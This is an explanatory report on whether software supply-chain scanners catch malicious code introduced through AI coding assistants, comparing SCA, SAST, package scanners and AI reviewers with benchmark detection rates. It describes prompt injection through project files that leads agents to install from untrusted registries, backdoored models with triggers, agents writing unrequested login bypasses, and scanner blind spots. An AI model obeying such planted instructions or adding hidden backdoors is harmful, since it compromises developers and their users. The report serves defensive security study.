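# Can software supply-chain scanners detect malicious code introduced by AI coding assistants?

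## How malicious code can arrive through an AI assistant, and which checks it meets

A software supply chain consists of the code a program's developers write (first-party code), the outside packages they install (dependencies), and the tools and servers that turn all this code into a release. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code somewhere in this chain so that the victims install it themselves. Dependencies give attackers the most opportunity. The code-hosting company GitHub estimated in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that dependencies make up at least 80 percent of the code in most applications. Software teams therefore run automated scanners over their dependencies and, increasingly, over their own code.

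AI coding assistants are language-model tools that write code. Early ones suggested a few lines at a time and left the rest to the developer. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* describes AI coding agents that can also run commands, edit files, install dependencies and call outside services. These agents now make choices that developers used to make, including which third-party code to run. Whether scanners catch malicious code that arrives this way depends on what the code looks like, how it got in, and which tools examine it.

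### Malicious code and vulnerabilities

One definition of malicious code from NIST, the US standards agency, is software "intentionally included or inserted in a system for a harmful purpose". A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and most definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry don't specify how the weakness got there. A backdoor, which is a deliberately placed way to gain access or cause harm, can be both, because an attacker can create one by intentionally leaving an ordinary-looking weakness in the code.

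In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted 50 documented flaws into inadvertent and intentional ones, then divided the intentional ones into malicious and non-malicious. If most flaws are accidents, they reasoned, more code review and testing should reduce them. If the serious ones are malicious, review and testing will help much less, and the money may be better spent on trustworthy programmers, penetration tests and virus detection. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* repeats Howard's objection that the flaw is the defect behind a virus's presence in a system, not the virus itself. That is a good reason to list flaws and malicious code separately, as most scanners do.

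Deliberate and accidental flaws are harder to tell apart in a given piece of code. Landwehr and colleagues conceded that "characterizing intention is tricky", since a feature for remote debugging can also give an attacker access. They still expected the distinction to work in practice, because nobody writes a Trojan horse by accident. That is surely right for a program that collects passwords and mails them to a stranger, but not for what GitHub calls a bugdoor, a backdoor disguised as a bug. For example, a tired developer and a saboteur could write identical password-reset functions that never check whether the reset link has expired. GitHub concluded that a good backdoor "can be indistinguishable from a normal programming mistake", and that investigators need clues from outside the code, such as a hijacked account behind the change. With an AI assistant that clue may be missing, since the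 change can come from the account of a developer who did nothing wrong.

The size of a code change doesn't show whether it is safe. MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the public CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, warns in its entry on embedded malicious code that a serious attack can fit into one or two lines almost anywhere in an application. The entry lists several manual and automatic detection methods and rates each as giving only partial coverage.

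If a backdoor looks like a common mistake, a tool that checks for such mistakes might flag it regardless of intent. CVE Find's *CWE-507 Detail* reproduces a note on Trojan horses from the CWE catalogue, which suggests that "regular" weaknesses can often describe malicious code but adds that nobody has investigated this closely.

### Four routes through the assistant

An AI assistant can introduce malicious code by recommending a harmful package as a dependency. Sometimes this is a real package whose latest version has turned malicious. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) calls this particularly devious when earlier versions were trustworthy and the change comes in a minor upgrade. Language models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register an invented name for a malicious package. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat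 Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five recent models and checked the packages in their answers against PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the package mentions were for packages that did not exist when the model answered, and all five models invented the same 104 names.

An invented package name does no harm until somebody registers it. Churilov found that outsiders had registered only about 1 percent of them within six months. The risk from any one suggestion is small, but at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, and one invented name became a malicious package after the experiment.

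**Planted instructions.** An agent may follow instructions in text that its user didn't write. According to Gumbley and Ryan, an attacker can put such text in the source code, a dependency, a rules file (standing instructions for the agent, kept in the project), or an outside tool that the agent uses. The text need not look like an attack. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) changed only ordinary project files, such as setup documentation and dependency lists, then asked agents to set the project up. The agents nearly always corrected an obviously misspelled package name, but they rarely objected when the documentation pointed them to an untrusted registry. Bagmar and Saraf also cite work by Qu and colleagues in which strongly defended agents refused every explicit malicious instruction, but 11.6 to 33.5 percent of attempts succeeded when the same payload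 was in documentation that the agent reused.

**A tampered assistant.** An attacker can compromise the assistant itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes models on public download sites that behave normally until a trigger appears, code repositories seeded so that an assistant learns to recommend insecure patterns, and shared plugin registries where one bad entry reaches every agent that installs plugins automatically. Attackers also target the editor extensions that connect developers to the model. According to the consultancy Thoughtworks, malicious versions of the Claude Code extension were on one editor's marketplace for about 11 hours in October 2026. They targeted the developer's machine, so a victim's project could have contained no malicious code.

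**Harmful code that nobody asked for.** The agent may also write malicious code with no attacker involved. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* lists this as a separate risk and notes that an agent can write such code and run it almost immediately. This case does not fit the definition of malicious code well. Landwehr and colleagues did not want to "endow programs with intentions" and used "malicious" as shorthand for code that a person introduced with malicious intent. When a model produces a hidden login bypass that nobody requested, there may be no such person. That hardly matters for detection, because a scanner examines the code without access to the motive, but it matters a good deal to anyone trying to decide afterwards whether the code was sabotage or a mistake.

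Attackers can combine these routes, for example by planting an instruction that makes the agent add a malicious dependency. What scanners can detect depends on whether the harm ends up in a package, in first-party code, or on the developer's machine with no trace in the project.

### One change, from prompt to release

A developer might ask an agent to add PDF export to a web application. The agent would pick a package, install it, write about two hundred lines of code to use it, run the tests and propose the result for merging.

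**Package installation** is the first point where harm can happen, because a package can run its own code while it installs. Churilov notes that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. Bagmar and Saraf found no coding agent that calls a security scanner before it installs a package. In the four agent programs they tested, the only barriers were the model's own judgement and, in some set-ups, a human who approves each command. Several of these programs let users switch that approval off. Bagmar and Saraf report that a simple automatic check of names, sources and versions closes most of the gap they measured.

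Next, the agent writes and runs code on **the developer's machine**, normally with the developer's own permissions. That machine holds source code and cloud credentials, and is sometimes connected to live systems. For this stage, Gumbley and Ryan recommend sandboxes, narrow privileges and logs of what the agent changes. These defences limit or record the damage but do not check whether the code is malicious.

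Most code scanning happens at the **pull request**, a proposed set of changes that a team reviews before merging. The changed lines are called the diff. Four kinds of tool may run at this point.

Software composition analysis (SCA) lists a project's dependencies and checks them against databases of known problems. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) recommends OSV-Scanner, a free SCA tool that looks up both vulnerabilities (record numbers beginning with CVE) and malicious packages (numbers beginning with MAL). The scanner can only find problems that someone has already recorded.

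Dependency review checks only the dependencies that a pull request changes. GitHub's version, described in *Dependency review*, compares the project's manifest (the file that names the packages it requires) and lock file (the exact versions, including packages that other packages pull in) before and after the change, and reports known vulnerabilities in whatever is new. A failed check blocks the merge only if the repository's owner has made the check compulsory. Indirect packages make up most of a project's dependencies. In GitHub's 2020 data, the median JavaScript project named 10 dependencies directly, while projects with a lock file had a median of 683 in all.

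Static analysis (SAST) searches source code for insecure patterns without running it. It uses rules that people write, some of which use taint analysis to trace data from a sensitive source, such as a password field, to a dangerous use. Teams mostly use SAST on first-party code, so in the PDF example it would scan the agent's two hundred lines but not the package.

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a code change and reports flaws or signs of malicious intent. It doesn't need a separate rule for each pattern. Some reviewers are given only the diff, while others also have tools for opening other files.

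In **the build**, which follows the merge, a server fetches the dependencies again, compiles the program and packages it. Some builds run earlier, on the pull request, and Bagmar and Saraf warn that these can execute newly added dependencies before any person has reviewed them. SCA can run again during the build or on a schedule, which helps when a package is recorded as malware only after the merge. Checks that read only the repository cannot find harmful code that was never in it. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) uses the term out-of-repository injection for attacks that alter the official release package but leave the public source clean, as happened to the file server vsFTPd.

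**A package registry** supplied the agent's PDF package, and the project will also be released through one if it is itself a package. Malicious-package scanners work mainly on registries. They look for signs of malware by inspecting a published package's contents or by running it and watching its behaviour. A private web application is not published to a registry, so registry scanners never check its first-party code.

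The earlier checks by SCA tools also depend on what the registry scanners find. SCA tools match packages against a public database of malicious packages run by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. OpenSSF fills the database from its own package-analysis project, the security firm Checkmarx and GitHub. Records take time to appear. Douglas, who works for the software firm Cloudsmith, writes that most malicious packages get a record within three days and advises teams to wait that long before they install anything new. If an agent installs a package an hour after its publication, a clean SCA result is therefore little evidence that the package is safe.

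### How to read a detection rate

Three numbers describe how well a scanner performs. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of malicious items that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, so a developer has more reason to believe an alarm when precision is high. An item may be a package, a pull request or a single function, and rates measured on one type do not carry over to another.

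Precision depends on how rare malicious items are. Let a share p of all items be malicious, let r be the recall and f the false positive rate. The scanner then correctly flags a share rp of all items and wrongly flags a share f(1 − p), so

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a team handles 10,000 changes, of which 10 are malicious, and its scanner has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. The scanner catches 9 of the 10 malicious changes but also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 9 of its roughly 109 alarms are real, a precision of about 8 percent. On a test set that is half malicious, the same scanner would have a precision of about 99 percent. High precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision in daily use.

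Nobody knows p for code from AI assistants. Older figures from GitHub show how much it can depend on what is counted. In a sample of 521 security advisories, 17 percent concerned explicitly malicious behaviour, but only 0.2 percent of the alerts developers received did, because the malicious packages had few users.

### Four views of what the scanners can do

People who accept all of this still disagree about how well the existing checks cope:

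- Malicious-package scanners are enough, because a harmful package has the same contents whether a person or a model chose it.
- Rule-based code analysis misses deliberate backdoors, because its rules describe familiar mistakes and an attacker can write code that breaks none of them.
- AI reviewers close that gap, because a language model can weigh what a change is for as well as how it is written.
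- The main failure lies in what scanners never examine, because an agent changes and runs a good deal that never appears in a pull request or a package database.

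## The threat categories that scanners report today

Most scanners sort their findings into fixed categories. If none of the categories covers the harm a change does, the scanner reports nothing, even when it works as designed. The categories are therefore a first test of the four views, and a malicious package fits them much better than a backdoor in first-party code does.

### Recorded vulnerabilities and recorded malware

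SCA tools report both vulnerabilities and malware, which require different responses. GitHub publishes advisories for both in its Advisory Database. An advisory for a vulnerability lists the affected versions and the earliest fixed one, so developers know which version to upgrade to. For malware, GitHub advises developers to stop using the package, because no version of it is safe.

That advice is too simple for a legitimate package that an attacker has hijacked. Douglas gives examples of both kinds of package. The record for "reuests", a misspelled imitation of the Python library Requests, covers every version because the whole package is malicious. The record for the compromise of Axios, a JavaScript library, covers only two versions. GitHub seems to have adjusted for this, since its *Dependabot malware alerts* lists a patched version, where one exists, among the contents of an alert.

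For malware records, OpenSSF's *malicious packages* accepts reports of packages with names close to a popular one (typosquatting), packages that copy the name of a company's internal package (dependency confusion), packages that attackers publish through a stolen account, and malicious prebuilt binaries. It excludes vulnerabilities and compromised infrastructure. Apart from the binaries, the accepted categories describe how an attacker gets a package installed. They would also fit a package that an AI agent picked by mistake, because the trick is the same whether it fools a person or a model.

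OpenSSF also accepts "security researcher activity", so a listed package need not have hurt anyone. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, gathered versions of npm packages that academic datasets and security advisories listed as malicious. After they removed duplicates and empty placeholders, three experts reviewed the remaining 7,787 and rejected 1,367, or about 18 percent, as false positives. A version stayed in only if at least two experts agreed that it did something recognisably malicious.

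An SCA tool doesn't make that judgement itself, because it never reads the code. Its lookup returns the same result whatever the package contains. Douglas illustrated this by running his own small scanner on a harmless dummy package that he had named "reuests", which is a listed name.

The same method can raise false alarms about a company's private packages. Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning developers about their dependencies, doesn't check whether a package comes from a public or a private registry. *Dependabot alerts paused for malware advisories* (2022) reports that most of the alerts users had questioned were about public packages with the same names as private ones. GitHub paused the malware alerts, then brought them back for npm in March 2026 as a separate category that users have to switch on (*Dependabot now detects malware in npm dependencies*, 2026). GitHub's current documentation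 still warns of false alarms when an internal package has the same name, version and ecosystem as a malicious one.

Coverage has grown quickly since then. GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) announced in July that the Advisory Database now imports OpenSSF's records. GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* explains that the import extends malware alerts to eight ecosystems, including Python, Java, Ruby and Rust. GitHub publishes these records without human review because it decided that a review queue of several days would help attackers more than it would help users. To limit the damage from bad data, the import stops if a batch is unusually large, and GitHub can withdraw a whole batch at once.

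The GitHub and OpenSSF databases overlap a lot. More than half of the new npm reports that reach OpenSSF each month come from GitHub, and GitHub's importer skips those reports to avoid re-importing its own data. A team that runs both Dependabot and OSV-Scanner is therefore checking much the same list twice, so clean results from both are only slightly better evidence than a clean result from one.

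Scanners differ more in when they report malware than in what they report. Dependabot's malware alerts cover packages in a repository's default branch, so they normally arrive after the merge. Douglas describes an OSV-Scanner check that runs on each pull request, compares its branch with the target branch, and fails if the change adds a listed malicious package. A team that wants to stop known malware before it merges needs a pull-request check like this one.

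Dependency review also runs on the pull request, but its documented categories are different. GitHub lists known vulnerabilities, licences, release dates and the number of projects that use each dependency, but does not mention malware advisories. The automated version, the dependency review action, raises an error for a vulnerability or a forbidden licence. Licence findings concern legal risk, not whether code is malicious.

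A package's release date and number of users could be more helpful than the formal warnings when AI agents add dependencies. If an attacker has just registered a package name that language models tend to invent, databases may not list it yet, but the package will probably be new and have few users. GitHub's *Reviewing dependency changes in a pull request* recommends looking at the number of users to avoid adding the wrong dependency by accident. Neither figure is a warning in itself, so someone has to check them, and many legitimate packages are also new and have few users.

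### Weakness classes for malicious code

SAST tools usually label their findings with numbers from the CWE catalogue. Most of the catalogue concerns mistakes, but CWE-506, embedded malicious code, covers any product with code that "appears to be malicious in nature". One of MITRE's examples is a payment program to which a developer has added a line that emails customers' card numbers to himself. The class is very broad, and MITRE tells users to look first for a better fit among its more specific children. These include:

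- CWE-507, a Trojan horse. In MITRE's *CWE-507* this is a product that looks useful but has hidden code that violates its user's security policy. Two further entries divide Trojan horses by whether they copy themselves. MITRE admits that almost any malicious code would qualify, since its author has to disguise it somehow.
- CWE-510, a trapdoor. MITRE's *CWE-510* defines it as hidden code that responds to a special input by letting someone past the normal security checks. A secret password that opens every account is the obvious case.
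- CWE-511, a logic or time bomb. MITRE's *CWE-511* covers code that disrupts a program at a certain time or when some condition holds, for instance by deleting data. The trigger may be a date, a counter or a random number.

A related entry, for hidden functionality, doesn't require malice. In MITRE's example, a designer leaves undocumented access features in a device solely to analyse failures, and attackers discover and use them. This may be the best available category for a debugging login that an AI agent adds without being asked, because nobody has to decide whether the agent meant harm.

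MITRE's catalogue has a suitable name for nearly every backdoor, but a tool may still fail to find one. For trapdoors, MITRE rates manual review of source code as highly effective and automated source code analysis as only partly effective. Both ratings come from a 2014 survey of detection methods, so they predate AI reviewers and are little evidence of how well those reviewers work.

To find logic bombs, MITRE suggests running the program's tests and closely inspecting any code that never executes. This is sensible because a bomb set for a date next year probably won't run during testing. MITRE classifies the method as automated static analysis, but it requires running the program and having a person read the unexecuted code.

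A CWE label on a scanner's coverage list doesn't mean that the scanner detects every form of that weakness. In version 2.26.1 of CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, GitHub counts 497 security queries (detection rules) covering 170 CWE entries in the default set, and the extended set adds 131 queries and 32 entries. According to *CodeQL CWE coverage*, GitHub links each query to the most precise entries that apply. A broad class can therefore appear on the list because of a query that matches only a small part of it.

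CWE-506 shows how small that part can be. GitHub's *Hard-coded data interpreted as code* documents a query with this label for Ruby programs. The query looks for hard-coded data, such as a string of hexadecimal digits, that the program later runs as code or uses to decide which file to load. GitHub considers this typical of a backdoor planted in a trusted code base by someone who wants to hide it from readers and scanners. It rates the query's precision as medium and includes it in the extended set but not the default one, so teams that use the default settings don't run it.

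The query would miss MITRE's example of the stolen card numbers because the offending line is ordinary code with nothing encoded in it. It would also miss a trapdoor that compares the password with a secret word, though a rule for passwords written into source code might well flag it. The password-reset function from the previous section, which never checks whether a link has expired, has no encoded data either. If a SAST tool reports it, it will report the missing check as an ordinary weakness.

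In that case the tool has found the backdoor but labeled it a mistake, which affects how the developer responds. A developer who receives a report of a missing check adds the check and moves on. For embedded malicious code, MITRE recommends removing it and then working to make sure no more remains. If an attacker steered the agent through a planted instruction, adding the check fixes one function but leaves the instruction in place, where it can cause another backdoor.

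### Behaviours that malicious-package scanners look for

Malicious-package scanners read a package's contents, so they can flag packages that no database lists yet. Their categories describe actions more than weaknesses. Guo and colleagues report that GuardDog, an open-source scanner from the monitoring company Datadog, has 22 rules. It applies them to a package's code and metadata (the descriptive information published with it). It checks the code partly with Semgrep, a static analysis tool that teams also use on first-party code. Two of the rules made over 90 percent of GuardDog's detections in the study. One looks for commands that npm runs automatically during installation, and the other looks for suspicious web addresses.

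Other scanners use different categories. Microsoft's OSSGadget searches for 133 text patterns, including encoded strings and code that a program assembles as it runs. Packj sorts 56 JavaScript functions into 10 kinds of permission and, in its static mode, flags every package that uses one of them. GENIE's query for stolen system information is much stricter, requiring at least three kinds of data about the machine to flow into the same web request. A Packj finding therefore shows what a package can do, while a GENIE finding is some evidence of theft. A developer who sees only the word "malicious" on a dashboard can't tell which kind of finding it refers to.

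Commercial products often combine several of these categories in one report. For example, SafeDep sells an app that checks the dependencies a pull request adds or updates and reports malicious or suspicious packages, vulnerabilities and risky licences. The "suspicious" label is useful because a package's purpose isn't always clear from its contents.

To compare tools with such different rules, Guo and colleagues built a common list of behaviours from 6,420 malicious npm package versions. They used GuardDog and OSSGadget to locate the suspicious lines, and had a language model collect the surrounding code and summarise what it did. They grouped similar summaries automatically, and three experts checked, named and merged the groups. This left eleven categories, nine of which are listed below with the number of versions that showed each behaviour.

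| Behaviour | What the code does | Versions | Share of 6,420 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command execution | Runs shell commands on the machine | 4,483 | 69.8% |
| Data exfiltration | Sends collected data to the attacker's server | 4,350 | 67.8% |
| Data collection | Gathers details such as the machine's name and its user's name | 4,207 | 65.5% |
| Command-and-control communication | Keeps a connection open to receive the attacker's orders | 327 | 5.1% |
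| Malicious download | Fetches and runs a further program | 288 | 4.5% |
| Persistence | Secures long-term access, for example by altering an installed application | 236 | 3.7% |
| Credential theft | Steals keys, access tokens, browser cookies or cryptocurrency wallets | 232 | 3.6% |
| Dynamic code execution | Builds or decodes code and runs it on the spot | 149 | 2.3% |
| Reverse shell | Gives a remote attacker an interactive command line | 63 | 1.0% |

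The other two categories are file manipulation, such as writing a harmful program to disk or deleting evidence, and web injection, which inserts malicious content into web pages. The shares add up to far more than 100 percent because one version can show several behaviours, with a median of three. Data collection and exfiltration occur together in 4,144 versions, so the typical malicious npm package gathers information about the machine and sends it to the attacker. About 82 percent of the versions declare a command that runs during installation.

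These counts describe what attackers publish rather than how many different attacks exist. The 6,420 versions belong to 4,286 packages, and attackers often reuse the same code under new names. The list also reflects malware that somebody had already caught, so a kind of attack that nobody has noticed in npm is unlikely to have a category. GuardDog and OSSGadget together flagged something in all but 68 of the versions, and the experts examined those 68 by hand.

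The eleven behaviours probably fit packages that an AI agent installs well, since the agent chooses from the same registry as everybody else. They fit first-party backdoors less well. A web application that accepts an expired reset link runs no shell command and sends no data to an outside server. Persistence is the closest match, because Guo and colleagues include the installation of backdoors in it. But their example, malware that injects code into another application on the victim's machine, such as the chat program Discord, doesn't much resemble a missing line in a login function.

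Even when a first-party backdoor fits one of these categories, the finding may be hard to use, because ordinary applications also collect data, contact servers and run commands. Guo and colleagues point out that the same JavaScript function can start a build script or a reverse shell, so a scanner needs further evidence of what the code is for.

### Verdicts from AI reviewers

A general-purpose AI reviewer has no fixed categories and writes its comments on a pull request in prose. More specialised products return a verdict. Datadog's Malicious PR Protection uses language models to read pull requests and labels each one malicious or benign. Its documentation, written while the product was still in preview, names four kinds of attack that it covers:

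- injection of malicious code
- attempts to steal secrets such as passwords and access keys
- pushing malicious packages
- tampering with the automated workflows that build and test a project

The first of these is broad enough to cover almost any backdoor added to first-party code, even one nobody has seen before. According to the documentation, the product also covered changes by a company's own developers, not just outsiders, which matters when an agent works through an employee's account. The product worked only with the default branches of GitHub repositories.

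The labels "malicious" and "benign" are a poor fit for subtle backdoors. When a missing check could be an oversight, calling it malicious may wrongly accuse the developer, while calling it benign suggests that an exploitable hole is harmless. A written finding that described the hole without assigning a motive would be more accurate, but harder to sort and count.

The language-model scanners that Guo and colleagues tested on packages also need a way to classify doubtful packages. SocketAI has a model score each package and treats those below 0.5 as harmless. IntelGuard gives its model reports of earlier malware and asks it whether the package's behaviour matches the package's stated purpose. The same check would suit code from an agent, because the developer's request is a statement of purpose, but the reviewer would need the request as well as the code.

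### Is there a category for AI authorship?

Datadog recommends its product partly as a way to keep up with the growing volume of AI-assisted changes, but neither its two verdicts nor its four kinds of attack indicate whether an AI wrote the code. The same is true of Guo and colleagues' eleven behaviours and GitHub's advisory types (reviewed vulnerabilities, unreviewed vulnerabilities and malware).

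Two of the schemes have a field for origin, but neither field has an obvious place to record that an AI model wrote or chose the code. MITRE's entry for embedded malicious code lists the stages of a product's life at which the weakness can be introduced: implementation, bundling, distribution and installation. OpenSSF's records give the source of each report, which identifies whoever found the malware.

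Not knowing whether a person or an AI agent added a dependency probably does little harm to detection, because the scanner looks up only the package's name and version. Authorship is more useful once the scanner has found something. An investigator who knows that an agent made the change can check the agent's instructions, its rules files and the other changes it made that day. Otherwise, the investigator may spend that time questioning a developer who only approved the change.

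### Coverage by tool class

The last column of the table covers new backdoors in first-party code, which by definition are not recorded in any database. A "yes" in that column means only that the tool has a category for reporting such a backdoor.

| Tool class | Categories it reports | What it examines | Does it need prior knowledge of the threat? | Does a new first-party backdoor fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
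| SCA | Known vulnerabilities, known malware, sometimes licences | Names and versions of dependencies | Yes, a published record of that package | No |
| Dependency review | Known vulnerabilities and licences, with release dates and numbers of users as background | Dependencies that a pull request changes | Yes for vulnerabilities, no for the other details | No |
| SAST | Weakness classes, mostly from the CWE list | Source code, usually first-party | It needs a rule for the pattern but no record of the particular attack | Partly: CWE-506 and its children fit, but a tool needs a matching rule and may report an ordinary mistake instead |
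| Malicious-package scanner | Suspicious behaviours, permissions or metadata | The contents of published packages, and sometimes what they do when run | It needs rules or examples from earlier malware but no record of that package | Rarely: the behaviours suit data theft better than a weakened check, and a private application is never published |
| AI reviewer | Written findings, or a verdict of malicious or benign | A code change, sometimes with the surrounding files | No record or specific rule, though some tools supply examples of earlier malware | Yes |

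## The view that malicious-package scanners catch harmful code whoever chose it

A registry serves the same files to everyone who requests a given version of a package. A package that steals passwords when a developer installs it also steals them when an AI agent does. A scanner that inspects those files works the same way whoever chose them, so its detection rate on ordinary npm malware should carry over to npm malware that agents install. Agents may well pick malicious packages more often than people do, which would give the scanner more malware to detect but wouldn't make any one package harder to recognise.

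The argument has one clear exception, which is a package containing text meant for AI agents, such as an instruction planted in its documentation. A person would probably ignore the text but an agent might follow it, so the harm depends on who installs the package. None of the eleven behaviours that Guo and colleagues found in npm malware covers such text, so their results don't show how often scanners catch it. The argument holds for other malicious packages, but how well scanners detect them is still an open question.

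### How GuardDog examines a package

The version of GuardDog that researchers tested combines evidence from a package's metadata, its install scripts (the commands that run during installation) and its source code. According to OpenSSF's *GuardDog*, the metadata checks look for signs such as a name that imitates a popular package, or prebuilt binary files inside the package. Many harmless packages need install scripts, for example to compile code, so GuardDog ignores a list of known legitimate patterns.

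Some of GuardDog's source-code rules match text. In the simplified version Datadog published, the rule for suspicious web addresses looks for one link-shortening service and for domain endings such as .xyz and .tk. Other rules use taint analysis. One covers the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep access keys, and matches only if those variables flow into a web request. A package that reads one variable to choose a language and separately downloads a weather forecast doesn't match.

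Datadog's *Introducing Guarddog 3.0* (2026) announced in June that YARA, a tool for matching patterns in files, would replace Semgrep, which had done GuardDog's taint analysis. According to PyPI's *GuardDog*, the scanner now rates a package as high risk only if the same file contains both a capability, such as network access, and a sign of a threat, such as a suspicious domain. The detection rates below are for the older Semgrep version and may not hold for the new one.

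### Learned detectors, sandboxes and language models

Machine-learning scanners learn from examples to tell malicious packages from harmless ones, and they differ mostly in which properties they measure. SAP uses 140 properties, 65 percent of which are counts of file types with no obvious bearing on security. MalPacDetector uses only 24, all chosen for their security relevance. Cerebro turns the code into a sequence of behaviours and has a small language model classify it, while ProfMal draws a graph of what the package does, partly by running it. EMPHunter groups the install scripts of new packages and ranks the ones that look unlike the rest, so it needs no examples of malware.

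A scanner can run a package in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and watch what it does. Packj has a mode for this. Running the code gives direct evidence of its behavior, but someone still has to decide whether an action such as opening a network connection was legitimate.

SocketAI and IntelGuard both use a large language model to judge whether code is malicious. SocketAI has the model write an initial report, criticise it, and then produce a final one. IntelGuard's developers distilled over 8,000 reports on past threats into a knowledge base. The tool searches this for known malicious code that resembles the code under review, and the model then compares the two. This retrieval step lets the model draw on precedents as well as its training.

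### Eleven scanners on the same npm packages

Guo and colleagues ran 11 tools in 16 variants on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 benign packages from npm. Earlier studies had mostly tested each tool on its own dataset, which made their results hard to compare. The table gives the main results but omits EMPHunter, which ranks packages instead of classifying them. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall, or from the number of false alarms where the study reports it.

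| Scanner | Main evidence | Recall | Precision | Benign packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | Language model with retrieved precedents | 93.82% | 98.24% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Taint analysis, install scripts, metadata | 89.92% | 96.99% | 2.5% |
| SAP (XGBoost) | Learned from 140 properties | 83.52% | 94.47% | 4.3% |
| ProfMal | Learned from behaviour graphs | 77.45% | 97.55% | 1.7% |
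| MalPacDetector (SVM) | Learned from 24 properties | 73.81% | 98.00% | 1–2% |
| SAP (decision tree) | Learned from 140 properties | 65.62% | 99.88% | 0.1% |
| Cerebro | Learned from behaviour sequences | 58.80% | 99.23% | under 1% |
| GENIE | Strict data-flow queries | 46.14% | 99.76% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model without retrieval | 44.41% | 98.21% | 0.7% |
| Packj (sandbox) | Observed behaviour | 95.47% | 56.82% | 64% |
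| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 91.56% | 50.41% | 79% |
| Packj (static) | Sensitive functions in the code | 98.69% | 50.41% | 86% |

Static Packj has the highest recall, but it flags almost every package. About 47 percent of the packages in the test were malicious, so a scanner that flagged every package would have a precision of 47 percent. Packj and OSSGadget barely improve on that, at 50 percent. Researchers often rank tools by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. IntelGuard has the highest F1 score, at 95.98 percent, followed by GuardDog at 93.32 percent.

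The benchmark may somewhat overstate the detection rates of both GuardDog and IntelGuard. The experts who confirmed the malicious packages judged only the code that GuardDog and OSSGadget had flagged, so malware that neither tool could locate was probably more likely to be left out of the dataset. One of the dataset's sources was Datadog's own malware collection, which GuardDog's developers had presumably studied. Guo also led IntelGuard's development, and its knowledge base of past threats could easily include some of the campaigns in the test. These concerns don't justify dismissing the results, but I would expect somewhat lower detection rates on malware that wasn't used to build either the tools or the benchmark.

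### Capability and intent

According to Guo and colleagues, most of the differences between the tools arise because a scanner can detect what a program's code can do (its capability) but has to infer the intent behind it.

Two Python packages from a second study by much the same team illustrate this. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PyGuard, a scanner for packages on PyPI. One of the two packages, gen_wrappers, fetches an image from a server on the user's own machine and encodes it as text. The other, gmgeoip, reads a system file that lists the machine's user accounts, encodes it in the same way and sends it to an outside website. GuardDog, OSSGadget and a third scanner, Bandit4Mal, all flagged gen_wrappers, which is harmless. The packages differ in which data they encode and where the result goes.

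Scanners differ in how much evidence of intent they require before flagging code. Packj and OSSGadget require very little. Many of OSSGadget's false alarms came from words such as "curl", the name of a common download program, in instructions and comments that never run. GENIE requires so much that it misses any theft involving fewer than three kinds of system data. GuardDog's taint rules fall in between. They flag private data flowing to an outside address, which is decent evidence of intent but not proof.

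A language model's ability to read code is not enough to catch malicious packages. SocketAI and IntelGuard both ran on GPT-4.1 mini, yet SocketAI's recall was 49 points lower. Guo and colleagues identify three causes. SocketAI's second stage prompts the model to challenge its initial findings, and the model often rejected correct ones. The model also gave cautious scores, which left real malware below the threshold of 0.5. SocketAI read at most 20 files per package, so it missed harmful code in the remaining files.

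Guo and colleagues credit IntelGuard's lead to the evidence it retrieves. That is plausible, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because a file limit and a self-critical prompt could also have affected the results. They also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description, and they acknowledge that the commercial service may do better. In the Python study, they ran SocketAI with different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-nano, and counted a package as malicious if any file looked malicious. Its recall there was 88.12 percent. The figure of 44.41 percent is therefore a result for one set-up on one registry and doesn't establish the limit of language models without retrieval.

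### Malware that the scanners are bad at finding

A scanner can have an average recall of 90 percent and still miss most packages with particular behaviours. GuardDog caught over 94 percent of the npm packages that stole data or ran system commands, but only 27 percent of those that injected content into web pages and 7 percent of those that built or decoded code as they ran. These failures hardly affect the average because such packages are rare. If attackers used these behaviours more often, GuardDog's average recall would fall.

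Scanners do best when several behaviours occur together. SAP's decision tree flagged 3.2 percent of packages that only collected data about the machine, but 79.3 percent of those that also sent the data elsewhere. Programs routinely read a computer's name, but posting it to a stranger's server is hard to explain innocently. Credential theft is harder to detect because legitimate login libraries use the same functions. Web injection is also hard to detect because it happens in the visitor's browser, whereas the tools analyse code that runs on a server or a developer's machine. Even IntelGuard's score fell from 98.5 percent on data theft to 62.5 percent on web injection.

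Some malware also lies outside the files that code scanners read. Of the malicious versions, 1,362 (21.2 percent) had a harmful command in the package's manifest and no malicious code in any JavaScript file. Guo and colleagues call this a structural blind spot that better code rules can't fix. A scanner that also reads the manifest, as GuardDog does, may still catch these packages.

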